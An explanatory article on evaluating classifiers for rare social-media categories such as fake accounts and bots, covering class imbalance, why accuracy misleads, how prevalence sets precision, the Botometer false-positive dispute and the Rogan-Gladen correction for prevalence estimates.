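# Evaluating classifiers for rare social-media categories: why accuracy misleads and what to report with it

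## Rare categories, classifiers and the confusion matrix

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. Social-media platforms use classifiers to find spam, automated accounts and fake profiles, and academic researchers build their own to study the same things. The categories they look for are rare. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimates that around one in twenty of Facebook's daily users is fake, and that several kinds of forbidden content each account for about one view in a thousand. Machine-learning researchers call this situation class imbalance.

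Imbalance matters because a classifier can make two kinds of error, missing a fake account or labelling a real one as fake. If 4 in every 100 accounts are fake, the classifier has 24 times as many chances to make the second error as the first. Any single summary measure of performance has to combine the two, and the common measures do so very differently.

### How a classifier reaches a decision

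Most bot detectors sort accounts into two classes, human or automated. In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe how these detectors are usually built. The designers first choose features, which are measurable facts about an account's profile, its behaviour, its links to other accounts and the language of its posts. They then train a model on accounts that human annotators or some other source have already labelled, and everyone who later uses those labels treats them as the truth. The model learns which combinations of features tend to go with each label.

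Once trained, the model takes in the features of a new account and returns a score, for example between 0 and 1. A two-day-old account with no picture that posts the same link every four minutes might score 0.93. A bakery that uses scheduling software to announce its bread each morning might score 0.71. A score of 0.93 does not necessarily mean a 93% chance that the account is a bot. The operator turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold, and the classifier flags every account that scores above it. With the threshold at 0.80, the classifier flags the link-poster but not the bakery. With the threshold at 0.70, the same model flags both.

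Flagging a post or account is separate from deciding what to do about it. Facebook's *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2019) lists responses to a violation that include removing the content, covering it with a warning screen and disabling the account. Cresci and colleagues point to a body of work on detectors that examine groups of accounts rather than single accounts, searching for actions with similar timing or connections that form a suspicious pattern. These methods also flag some accounts and not others, so the same confusion matrix applies to them.

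### Spam, bots and fake accounts

"Spam" describes content, "bot" describes how someone operates an account, and "fake" describes what an account pretends to be. The three categories overlap a good deal, and people often use the words as if they meant the same thing.

Cresci and colleagues define bots as accounts that are totally or partially automated. They chose automation because it is an objective criterion, whereas defining bots by intent or by skill at imitating humans is more subjective. Under this definition, many bots are harmless, and some are useful, such as those that collect news stories for their followers.

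Facebook defines fake accounts differently. According to Meta's transparency page *Fake Accounts*, the category includes accounts created to break the rules and personal profiles that represent a business, an organisation or a non-human entity such as a pet. A personal profile for a pet therefore counts as fake even if it involves no automation or ill will. Meta says it prioritises fake accounts intended to cause harm, many of which are used in spam campaigns.

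Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines spam broadly as content that people share in deceptive or annoying ways or that misleads users to drive engagement. Bots may publish it, or one person may spread it through several accounts. The definition does not exclude spam that a real person posts under a real name.

An account can belong to all three categories (a fake profile that runs a script to post advertisements) or to just one (the dog, or an openly automated weather service). Platforms sometimes count these categories separately. Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data*, reported that TikTok's US business had removed more than 14 million fake accounts and stopped the creation of nearly 65 million spam accounts. The definitions also change. Meta stopped counting phishing, the attempt to trick people out of passwords and similar details,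 as spam from the third quarter of 2023, according to *Corrections and adjustments*, its log of changes to its published statistics.

The definition of a category determines what counts as a classifier's mistake. Cresci and colleagues criticise an earlier test in which Gallwitz and Kreil ran a widely used bot detector on prominent accounts, including those of members of the US Congress and Nobel laureates. Teams of media managers usually run such accounts through dedicated software, so the accounts are a poor sample of the people on a platform. If "bot" means "partially automated", a flag on a senator's account is not obviously wrong. Cresci and colleagues hold that evaluators should use the detector's own definition or be very clear about how theirs differs. They concede that a detector tested only on the kind of bot it was built for may fail on the next kind, and that only a test on different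 bots would reveal this.

The rare category that a classifier is built to detect is called the positive class, and everything else is the negative class. "Positive" is used here as in a positive medical test and doesn't imply approval.

### How rare the categories are

The prevalence, or base rate, of the positive class is its true share of a population. Platforms can only estimate prevalence, usually by having reviewers label a sample, and the estimates they publish are shares of quite different things.

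In its *Report March 2026* (2026), submitted under the European Union's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, Meta estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's worldwide daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. These estimates are similar to earlier ones. Facebook reported 5% in 2019 and, according to the trade news site Social Media Today, kept to that figure for a long time before reporting 3% and then 4% in the first two quarters of 2025.

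However, the 2019 figure was a share of monthly active accounts, and Meta's explanation of the method still describes the measure that way, while the March 2026 report uses daily active people. The 5% of 2019 and the 5% of late 2025 are therefore not strictly comparable. Someone who visits once a month is included in the monthly count but missing from the daily count on most days, and a person with three accounts can be counted three times as accounts but should be counted only once as a person.

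A second estimate covers all of the company's main products. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, states that in the fourth quarter of 2025 less than 5% of the daily active people on Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp consisted solely of "violating" accounts. These are accounts that Meta believes are meant to be used in ways that break its terms of service, including bots and spam accounts. The estimate excludes anyone who has at least one active account in good standing, even if their other accounts are violating. Suppose a service has 100 users with one genuine account each, and one of them also runs 20 spam accounts. Spam accounts then make up 20 of the 120 accounts, or a sixth of the total. But if the company correctly traces all 21 accounts to their owner, the share of people who consist solely of violating accounts is zero.

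Meta acknowledges in the filing that the estimate is imprecise, because it rests on reviewers' judgement of a limited sample and encryption gives them less information for WhatsApp. The estimate was also higher than the previous one, which Meta attributes to a change of method that quarter rather than to growth in violating accounts. Facebook's own figure rose from 4% to 5% in the same quarter, so that rise is not good evidence of a surge in fake accounts. Meta intends to publish the company-wide estimate once a year, in its annual report, so the late 2025 figure is the current one.

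Forbidden content is much rarer, and its prevalence is measured by views. For example, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook is the share of all content views in which the user saw nudity that broke the rules. The table shows the figures for the second quarter of 2026, from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), beside the estimates for accounts.

| Category | Estimate | Period | Share of |
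|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts, Facebook | about 4%, then 5% | Q3 and Q4 2025 | daily active people on Facebook |
| "Violating" accounts only, all main Meta products | under 5% | Q4 2025 | daily active people across the products |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.20–0.21% | Q2 2026 | content views |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.14–0.15% | Q2 2026 | content views |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.07–0.08% | Q2 2026 | content views |

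Some categories are even rarer. In 2019, Facebook found that the prevalence of terrorism content, and of child nudity and sexual exploitation content, was too low to measure with its standard method. It could say only that fewer than three in 10,000 views contained violations of each policy.

A category's share of views can differ from its share of posts. One violent video that 10,000 people watch adds as many views as 10,000 violent videos with one viewer each, but a classifier that checks posts has one video to check in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Meta's measurement is also incomplete because it samples only the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views and leaves out private conversations.

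Measured prevalence also depends on how reviewers label the samples. The measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta attributes this apparent increase of about half to better training and new workflows for the reviewers. Meta also announced there that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools in measuring prevalence, so small differences between 2025 and 2026 should be interpreted with care.

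The number of accounts a platform removes, which headlines often feature, differs from the share of its accounts that are fake. Meta acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, an increase of nearly 60%, while the estimated share of fakes rose from 4% to 5%. In evidence to a British parliamentary committee, Meta (2026) said recent quarterly totals ranged from 687 million to 1.4 billion. Facebook (2019) explained that such swings can occur when an unsophisticated attacker creates, say, a hundred million accounts and the company removes them all at once. The removal count rises by a hundred million, but nobody sees the accounts and they never count as active users. The removal count also excludes the millions of sign-ups that Meta blocks each day.

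The published prevalence therefore covers only the fake accounts that remain after the platform's defences have acted. A classifier that screens new registrations handles a far higher share of fakes than one that re-examines established accounts, even on the same platform in the same week.

### The four cells

To evaluate a classifier, someone runs it on cases that already have labels and compares each decision with the label. With two classes there are only four possible outcomes. For a detector of fake accounts they are:

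- **True positive (TP):** the account is fake and the classifier flags it.
- **False negative (FN):** the account is fake and the classifier lets it pass.
- **False positive (FP):** the account is genuine and the classifier flags it.
- **True negative (TN):** the account is genuine and the classifier lets it pass.

A table of the four counts is a confusion matrix, so named because it shows which classes the classifier confuses with each other. Authors differ on whether the true classes go in the rows or the columns, so it is worth checking the headings before reading one. The basic measures are all fractions made from these cells:

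- **Prevalence** is the share of all cases that are positive: (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN).
- **Accuracy** is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right: (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN).
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive: TP / (TP + FP).
- **Recall**, also called sensitivity or the true positive rate, is the share of positive cases that the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN).
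- **False positive rate** is the share of negative cases that the classifier flags: FP / (FP + TN). One minus this rate is the specificity.

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both involve false positives. Precision is a fraction of the flagged accounts, while the false positive rate is a fraction of all genuine accounts, a very large group on a platform where nearly everyone is genuine.

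### Two detectors and 100,000 accounts

A hypothetical platform has 100,000 accounts, of which 4,000 are fake. The prevalence is 4%, about what Meta estimated for Facebook in the third quarter of 2025. Two invented classifiers, Detector A and Detector B, each examine every account. The example assumes that the true status of every account is known, although no real platform has this information.

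**Detector A**

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 3,200 (TP) | 800 (FN) | 4,000 |
| Genuine | 1,920 (FP) | 94,080 (TN) | 96,000 |
| Total | 5,120 | 94,880 | 100,000 |

**Detector B**

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 1,600 (TP) | 2,400 (FN) | 4,000 |
| Genuine | 192 (FP) | 95,808 (TN) | 96,000 |
| Total | 1,792 | 98,208 | 100,000 |

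## Why accuracy hides failure on the rare class

Detector A classifies 97,280 of the 100,000 accounts correctly and Detector B 97,408, so their accuracies are 97.28% and 97.41%. Both accuracies are high, and B's is slightly higher even though it misses 2,400 of the 4,000 fake accounts, three times as many as A. A program that called every account genuine would still score 96%, because it would be right about all 96,000 genuine accounts. A classifier like this, which puts every case in the majority class, is called the trivial baseline.

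### Accuracy as a weighted average

Accuracy has two parts, one from the true positives and one from the true negatives. The true positives are the fake accounts multiplied by recall, and the fake accounts are all accounts multiplied by prevalence. True positives therefore make up prevalence × recall of all cases. By the same reasoning, true negatives make up (1 − prevalence) × specificity. Adding the two gives:

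accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

At 4% prevalence, recall has a weight of 0.04 and specificity a weight of 0.96. For the two detectors:

- Detector A: 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.98 = 0.9728
- Detector B: 0.04 × 0.40 + 0.96 × 0.998 = 0.9741

One percentage point of specificity affects accuracy as much as 24 points of recall. B's recall is 40 points lower than A's, which lowers its accuracy by 1.6 points, but its specificity is only 1.8 points higher, and that raises its accuracy by 1.73 points. B misses 1,600 more fake accounts than A and wrongly flags 1,728 fewer genuine ones, so it classifies 128 more accounts correctly.

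In *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, Ferrer (2022) writes the same identity in terms of errors, as the sum of each class's share times its error rate, and notes that when classes are highly unequal in size, the total becomes rather insensitive to errors on the small ones. Meta estimates that adult nudity, which it forbids, makes up 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook, so a program that approved everything would be right about more than 99.9% of views. Finding every violation with no false alarms would raise its accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

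Prevalence sets the weights, so it can also change which detector has the highest accuracy. The table assumes that each detector's recall and specificity stay the same as the share of fakes varies.

| Prevalence | Trivial baseline | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.00% | 97.82% | 99.20% |
| 4% | 96.00% | 97.28% | 97.41% |
| 5% | 95.00% | 97.10% | 96.81% |
| 50% | 50.00% | 89.00% | 69.90% |

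The ranking of A and B reverses at a prevalence of about 4.3%. Meta's estimates for Facebook in the last two quarters of 2025 were 4% and 5%, so a test that matched the platform's mix could have ranked B higher in one quarter and A higher in the next, with no change in either program.

### A useful detector that scores below the baseline

A third detector with the same 80% recall as A but a 5% false positive rate would flag 3,200 fake accounts and 4,800 genuine ones. Its accuracy would be 94.4%, lower than the 96% from flagging no accounts.

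The detector has still learned something about which accounts are fake. Of the 8,000 accounts it flags, 40% are fake, ten times the share in the population. A team that checked those accounts by hand would find 80% of the platform's fakes by reviewing 8% of its accounts. A platform that suspended every flagged account automatically would lock out 4,800 real users, and might reasonably prefer to suspend no one. The detector's value depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which accuracy does not measure.

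The detector's accuracy falls below the baseline's because it adds more errors than it corrects. The baseline's errors are the 4,000 fake accounts it misses. Each true positive corrects one of those errors and each false positive adds a new one, so a detector beats the baseline only if more than half of the accounts it flags are fake. That is hard to achieve for a rare category, and many detectors that would help a human reviewer fall short of it.

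### Reporting the gain over the baseline

An obvious remedy is to report the share of the baseline's errors that a detector removes. When the positive class is the minority, this share is (TP − FP) / (TP + FN). Detector A removes 1,280 of the 4,000 errors, or 32%, and Detector B removes 1,408, or 35%. The third detector's result is −40% because it makes 5,600 errors, 1,600 more than the baseline.

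Ferrer recommends a more general version, which divides the cost of a system's errors by the cost of the best naive system, one that always gives the same answer. If both kinds of error cost the same, A scores 0.68, B 0.65 and the third detector 1.40. Ferrer advises either discarding any system that scores above 1 and always giving the least costly answer, or adjusting the system's threshold. With costs that reflect the hand-checking team's priorities, the third detector could score below 1.

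Reporting the gain over the baseline is better than reporting accuracy alone. Saying that A and B remove about a third of the baseline's errors gives a much more sober picture than saying they are 97% accurate, and a negative gain shows that a detector makes more mistakes than the baseline.

But on any one test set, the gain is just accuracy on a different scale, so B still ranks ahead of A. The gain also doesn't distinguish missed fakes from genuine users wrongly flagged. A detector that caught 1,408 of the 4,000 fakes and never flagged a genuine user would score 35%, and so would one that caught all 4,000 and wrongly flagged 2,592 genuine users.

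### From tornado forecasts to the "accuracy paradox"

This objection to accuracy is older than machine learning. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes the experimental tornado forecasts that John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued for 18 districts in the spring of 1884. Finley predicted a tornado in 100 of 2,803 forecasts and no tornado in the rest, and 96.6% of the forecasts were correct. Two months after he published the results, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that they rested on a "serious fallacy", the assumption that the two kinds of forecast were equally difficult. Predicting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

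Finley's forecasts were still informative. Tornadoes followed 28 of the 100 warnings, although they occurred in fewer than 2% of all forecast periods, and Finley had warned of 28 of the 51 tornadoes. Like the third detector, Finley had lower accuracy than the baseline but picked out the rare event much better than chance. Within six months of Finley's paper, Gilbert and two others, including the philosopher C. S. Peirce, had proposed better measures, which Murphy notes are still in use. The army stopped the forecasts in 1887 because the general in charge believed they would do more harm than the tornadoes, according to the US National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*.

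Machine-learning researchers took up the argument more than a century later. *The Case against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms* (Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi, 1998) is the best-known early statement. Researchers routinely ranked induction algorithms, which are programs that learn classifiers from examples, by their accuracy on standard datasets. Provost and colleagues examined this practice using common algorithms and benchmarks, and concluded that relying on accuracy cast doubt on those studies' findings. They argued instead for ROC analysis, which compares recall with the false positive rate across many thresholds.

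Provost and Fawcett (2001), in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, wrote that using accuracy assumes that class proportions where the classifier will be used are "constant and relatively balanced" and that both kinds of error are equally harmful. They thought both assumptions were rarely true. They reported that imbalances of around 100 to 1 were common in fraud detection and that the ratio exceeded a million to 1 in some other applications. At 999 to 1, always predicting the common class gives 99.9% accuracy, which may be hard for a learning algorithm to beat.

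The same problem affects training. Provost (2000), in *Machine Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets 101*, pointed out that most learning algorithms are designed to maximise accuracy. If 99% of the examples belong to one class, such an algorithm may well assign every example to that class, which is a sensible result given its objective. A designer who relies on accuracy may therefore produce a useless classifier without noticing.

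The term "accuracy paradox" dates back to at least Bruckhaus (2006), an item in the data-mining newsletter KDnuggets titled *Tilmann Bruckhaus on the "The Accuracy Paradox"*. Bruckhaus observed that a highly accurate model can be trivial to build and useless, and that the less accurate of two models may benefit an organisation more. This is a paradox only if one expects accuracy to measure usefulness. Eric Siegel uses the similar term "accuracy fallacy" for a different problem, which is quoting the accuracy a classifier would have if half of all cases were positive, as researchers did when they reported predicting psychosis with 90% accuracy. For Detector A, that would mean quoting the 89% in the last row of the table above.

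### When accuracy is enough

Accuracy is statistically stable even when one class has very few cases, because it is calculated mostly from the common class. On the example platform, 96% of the cases are genuine accounts, so accuracy depends little on how well a classifier detects the fakes. *ROC vs. Accuracy vs. AROC*, a blog post summarising a discussion with Foster Provost, lists this stability among the arguments for accuracy. It also notes that people understand accuracy immediately, and that accuracy measures the decisions a classifier actually makes instead of those it might make at other thresholds.

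The best argument for accuracy is that if missing a fake account and flagging a genuine one are equally bad, the better detector is the one that makes fewer mistakes. Detector B, which makes 128 fewer mistakes than A, is then better even though fakes are rare. Accuracy ranks detectors correctly at any prevalence, provided that the two errors are equally bad and the test set has the same mix of fake and genuine accounts as the platform. Provost and Fawcett's demand for balanced classes is therefore stricter than necessary.

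*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) shows that correcting for imbalance by reflex can do harm. Treating the two classes as if they were the same size assumes that errors on the rare class are worse in proportion to its rarity. At 4% prevalence, this means that missing one fake account is as bad as wrongly flagging 24 users. Some platforms might accept that ratio for a prompt asking users to confirm a phone number, but probably not for a suspension. Anyone who uses plain accuracy also makes an assumption, usually without saying so, that the two kinds of error are equally bad.

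When the classes are nearly equal in size, high accuracy guarantees reasonable performance on both. If half the accounts are fake, a detector with 90% accuracy must have recall and specificity of at least 80% each. But if 4% are fake, a detector can reach 97% accuracy with a recall of only 25%.

### How balanced is "balanced"?

Accuracy remains a standard measure in research on bots. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), which presents a detector for bots driven by language models, lists it first among four standard metrics. *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model* (2025) also includes accuracy but warns that it may mislead on imbalanced data.

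Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Social Bot Detection via Structural Information Theory*, explain that they use accuracy to judge the overall performance of their detector, UnDBot, because the numbers of benign and malicious accounts in their data are "relatively balanced". They tested it on four collections of Twitter accounts, and their published counts can be used to check this. Bots are the majority in all four, so the trivial baseline calls every account a bot and its accuracy equals the share of bots.

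| Data set | Bots (= trivial baseline) | UnDBot's accuracy | Baseline errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2015 | 63.2% | 89.1% | 70% |
| Cresci-2017 | 72.7% | 93.5% | 76% |
| Botwiki-2019 | 91.5% | 93.2% | 20% |
| Pronbots-2019 | 92.4% | 92.7% | 4% |

The justification is tolerable for the first two. Their classes aren't equal, but UnDBot beats the baseline by a wide margin and its accuracy reflects real success. The other two are heavily imbalanced, as Peng and colleagues say later in the paper.

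In Pronbots-2019, the rare class is humans. The collection has 17,882 bots and 1,481 humans, whom Peng and colleagues added to make the data more realistic. UnDBot's accuracy of 92.7% hides its failure on the humans. Its precision of 92.75% and recall of 99.88% imply that it recognised only about 85 of them and labelled the other 1,400 or so as bots. Another method in the comparison reached 92.36% accuracy with a recall of 100%, which means it labelled practically every account a bot.

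A balanced data set can also have an unbalanced test set. In *MAG-Bot*, Zhao and Qi (2026) assembled 2,000 bots and 2,000 humans to test a system in which several language-model agents examine different aspects of an account. But they kept the original division into training and test data, and the 585 test accounts were 421 bots and 164 humans. MAG-Bot's accuracy was 70.2%, well above the 58.5% of a single language model but below the 72.0% that calling every account a bot would have scored.

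Zhao and Qi report a majority baseline, but they took the majority from the training data, where most accounts were human. Their baseline therefore labels every account human and scores 28.0%, and almost any detector looks good beside that. The choice is defensible as a simulation of real use, since an operator may not know the mix of accounts in advance, but it doesn't show how much of a score the test set's own mix could account for. On this test set, two conventional classifiers trained on account features scored 72.6% and 73.3%, barely above the 72.0% from labelling every account a bot. MAG-Bot picked out bots slightly better than chance, since 78% of the accounts it flagged were bots, against 72% of all accounts in the test set.

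## How prevalence sets precision and distorts bot counts

MAG-Bot's precision was as high as 78% mainly because 72% of the accounts in its test set were bots. If it kept the same recall and false positive rate on a platform where 4% of accounts are bots, only about 5% of the accounts it flagged would be bots. Precision depends on how common the category is as well as on the detector, and for rare categories prevalence often matters more.

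### Deriving precision from recall and prevalence

True positives make up prevalence × recall of all accounts, as in the formula for accuracy. False positives make up (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate. Precision is the true positives divided by everything flagged, so:

precision = prevalence × recall / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

This is Bayes' rule applied to classifiers. It converts the chance that a fake account is flagged (recall) into the chance that a flagged account is fake (precision). For Detector A on the example platform, precision is 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.0192), or 62.5%.

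The table holds A's recall at 80% and its false positive rate at 2%, and changes only the share of fakes among 100,000 accounts.

| Prevalence | Fake accounts flagged | Genuine accounts flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 1,000 | 97.56% | 89.00% |
| 4% | 3,200 | 1,920 | 62.50% | 97.28% |
| 1% | 800 | 1,980 | 28.78% | 97.82% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 1,998 | 3.85% | 97.98% |

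In the last three rows, the number of false positives hardly changes, because nearly all accounts are genuine and A wrongly flags 2% of those. True positives fall in proportion to prevalence, from 3,200 to 80. Accuracy still rises, because it depends more on A's 98% specificity as bots become rarer. Judged by accuracy alone, A would seem to work best on the platform where 96 of every 100 accounts it flags are genuine.

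Dividing the true positives by the false positives gives a version that is easier to use in one's head:

fakes per genuine account among the flagged = (recall / false positive rate) × fakes per genuine account in the population

A's recall is 40 times its false positive rate. At 4% prevalence, the platform has 1 fake account for every 24 genuine ones, so A flags 40 fakes for every 24 genuine accounts it flags. B's recall is 200 times its false positive rate, so it flags 200 fakes for every 24 genuine accounts, a precision of 89.3%. At 0.1% prevalence, however, B's precision falls to 16.7%.

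For very rare categories, only a lower false positive rate raises precision much. At 0.1% prevalence, raising A's recall from 80% to 100% would lift its precision only from 3.85% to 4.8%. If recall stayed at 80%, A's false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.08% for half of its flags to be right.

### The same problem in computer security

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is an early description of this problem in intrusion detection systems, which search computer logs for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy means ignoring prevalence when judging what a positive result means. Axelsson's example is a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

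Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, make the prevalence 2 in 100,000. If a system caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on just 1 harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Recall affects that share far less. If the system with the lower false alarm rate caught 70% of intrusions instead of all of them, the share of real alarms would drop only from 66% to 58%.

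The installation is hypothetical, but the arithmetic holds for any detector of rare events. The number of false alarms people will tolerate is less certain. Axelsson thought that a security officer would start ignoring a system if half its alarms were false. He based this on research in places such as power stations and steel mills, because nobody had tested it for intrusion detection. A platform might tolerate more false alarms if a flag led only to a quick check by a reviewer.

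### The dispute over Botometer

Researchers argued for years about false positives from Botometer, an Indiana University tool that gave Twitter accounts a score between 0 and 1. Social scientists used it to count bots, often by choosing a threshold and treating every account that scored above it as a bot.

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer on accounts they thought anyone could classify. They used five data sets: German members of parliament, members of the US Congress, obvious bots (most openly labelled as such), a few German-language bots, and a mixed set that Botometer's developers had annotated. They collected daily scores for 4,134 accounts, 40% of them bots, over three months in 2019. They then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, to imitate Twitter as a whole.

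At a threshold of 0.76, the resampled data, which assumed that 15% of accounts were bots, gave a precision of 59% and a recall of 20%. When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser used only the German politicians and the obvious bots, precision was 24% and recall 10%. By Bayes' rule, the error rates that produced the 59% precision would give a precision of about 84% in the accounts as collected, and about 25% on a platform where 4% of accounts are bots. The 15% was an earlier estimate made with Botometer, so the true precision on Twitter may have been lower than 59%.

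The scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the obvious bots and 7% of the German politicians scored above 0.76 on at least one day and below it on another. A researcher who repeated a study a week later could have counted different accounts as bots.

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, called the whole field of social bot research "fundamentally flawed". Part of their evidence comes from accounts known to belong to humans. Botometer gave 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter a score above 0.5 in April 2018, but only 0.4% in May 2019. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the developers had meanwhile added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. If so, the improvement is poor evidence of how Botometer treated other accounts. In tests in May 2019, it flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and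 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa.

They also examined accounts that Botometer had flagged in realistic settings:

- **Vaccine tweets.** A published study had scored 5.1 million accounts that tweeted about vaccines and counted 197,971 as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil took every 1,500th account on that list. Of the 121 that still existed, they judged 116 to be human-operated with no sign of automation and 5 to be harmless bots.
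- **Followers of German parties.** Keller and Klinger had reported that 9.9% of the parties' Twitter followers were bots during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil applied the same threshold of 0.76 to the followers in May 2019 and got 51.8%. They inspected 109 of the flagged accounts and found no bots. More than a fifth of the 109 had posted only one tweet.

The 47% for Congress is a false positive rate, because every account in that group belonged to a human. The vaccine check measured precision, which was about 4%. Precision can be that low even if the detector isn't terrible. Detector A would have similarly low precision if 1 account in 1,000 were fake.

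Cresci and colleagues, who include two of Botometer's developers, reject much of this. They object to using politicians and laureates as test cases, and they argue that Gallwitz and Kreil didn't really repeat the study of party followers, because they used a different version of the model on a different set of accounts. That is a fair point, so the jump from 9.9% to 51.8% can't be blamed on the original study.

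Their other objections are weaker. One is that Gallwitz and Kreil inspected only 0.04% of the flagged followers, but the number of accounts inspected matters more than the fraction. If even a tenth of the flagged accounts had been bots, a representative sample of 109 would almost certainly have included some. Another is that Gallwitz and Kreil labelled accounts as human even though they cross-posted through other apps. Gallwitz and Kreil describe eight accounts that posted through games or other services, and counting all eight as bots would put the precision at about 7%. As for suspended and deleted accounts, 11 on the vaccine list had disappeared. If all 11 were bots, the precision for that list would rise from 4% to 12%.

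Gallwitz and Kreil also cite a study of the debate over mask-wearing in which researchers labelled 500 randomly chosen accounts by hand. They found no bots, while Botometer flagged 29 of the accounts (5.8%). A random sample is better evidence than flagged accounts alone because it also covers the accounts that Botometer passed. Other researchers did the labelling, so the objections to how Gallwitz and Kreil labelled accounts don't apply. There is a strong case against trusting Botometer's flags without checking them, but not for calling the entire field worthless, since Gallwitz and Kreil examined one tool and, as Cresci and colleagues point out, many detectors work differently.

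### The developers' advice on using scores

Botometer's developers, Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, recommend in *Botometer 101* (2022) that researchers check its flags against a hand-labelled batch of accounts from their own data, to find out whether the tool is useful there at all and which threshold works best. They advise researchers who can't do that to repeat their analysis at several thresholds.

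Their own demonstration shows that changing the threshold can reverse a comparison. They collected 2,000 tweets about each of two cryptocurrencies and 2,000 about Apple's shares, then kept those from English-language accounts. With a threshold of 0.5, likely bots posted a larger share of the tweets about either cryptocurrency than of the tweets about Apple. With a threshold of 0.7, Apple had the largest share. Many of the cryptocurrency tweets came from accounts with scores around 0.6, while more of the Apple tweets came from accounts with scores near 1.

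Yang and colleagues therefore prefer comparing distributions of scores to counting accounts above a threshold. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also advise against comparing distributions, because the distributions in their data sets had different shapes even when the share of bots was the same. A difference between two distributions may reflect the kinds of humans and bots in each group rather than the number of bots.

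Botometer also offers a "complete automation probability", which does take prevalence into account. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a raw score of 0.96 corresponds to a probability of 90%, meaning that 90% of accounts with at least that score are bots. They call the other 10% a false positive rate, but by the usual definition it is one minus precision, so it changes with prevalence. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, the calculation assumes that 15% of accounts are bots. If only 4% were, the probability would fall from 90% to 68%.

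### What a count of flags measures

Many studies are designed to estimate how many bots there are rather than to identify which accounts are bots. Machine-learning researchers call this task quantification. The obvious method, which they call "classify and count", is to run the classifier and report the share of cases it flags. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich, 2021) describes it as a trivial approach that gives poor results in many situations.

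The flagged share consists of true positives and false positives:

flagged share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

On the example platform, A flags 5.12% of accounts although 4% are fake. If only 0.1% were fake, A would flag 2.08%, about 21 times the true share. Even with no fakes, it would flag 2%.

The count is right only if false positives equal false negatives, as *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) explains. For A, this happens at a prevalence of about 9.1%. A's count is too high below that prevalence and too low above it. B produces very few false positives but misses 60% of fakes, so its count is too low at any prevalence above about 0.33%. On the example platform, B flags 1.79% of accounts. Two research teams studying the same 100,000 accounts, one with A and the other with B, could report bot shares that differ by a factor of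 nearly three.

Counting flags also hides changes over time. If fakes on a platform increased tenfold, from 0.1% to 1% of accounts, the share of accounts that A flags would rise only from 2.08% to 2.78%.

Adding up a classifier's scores as if they were probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, point out that the scores may never have matched real frequencies, and that the data may differ from the classifier's training data.

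### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the recall and false positive rate are known, the true prevalence can be calculated from the flagged share. Rearranging the last formula gives:

flagged share = false positive rate + prevalence × (recall − false positive rate)

Subtracting the false positive rate from both sides and dividing by the bracket leaves:

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

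Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. In machine learning the same formula goes by the name "adjusted count". For Detector A it recovers the true share in both cases:

- 4% fake: (0.0512 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.0312 / 0.78 = 0.04
- 0.1% fake: (0.02078 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.00078 / 0.78 = 0.001

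Detector B's very different count on the example platform leads to the same answer: (0.01792 − 0.002) / (0.40 − 0.002) = 0.04.

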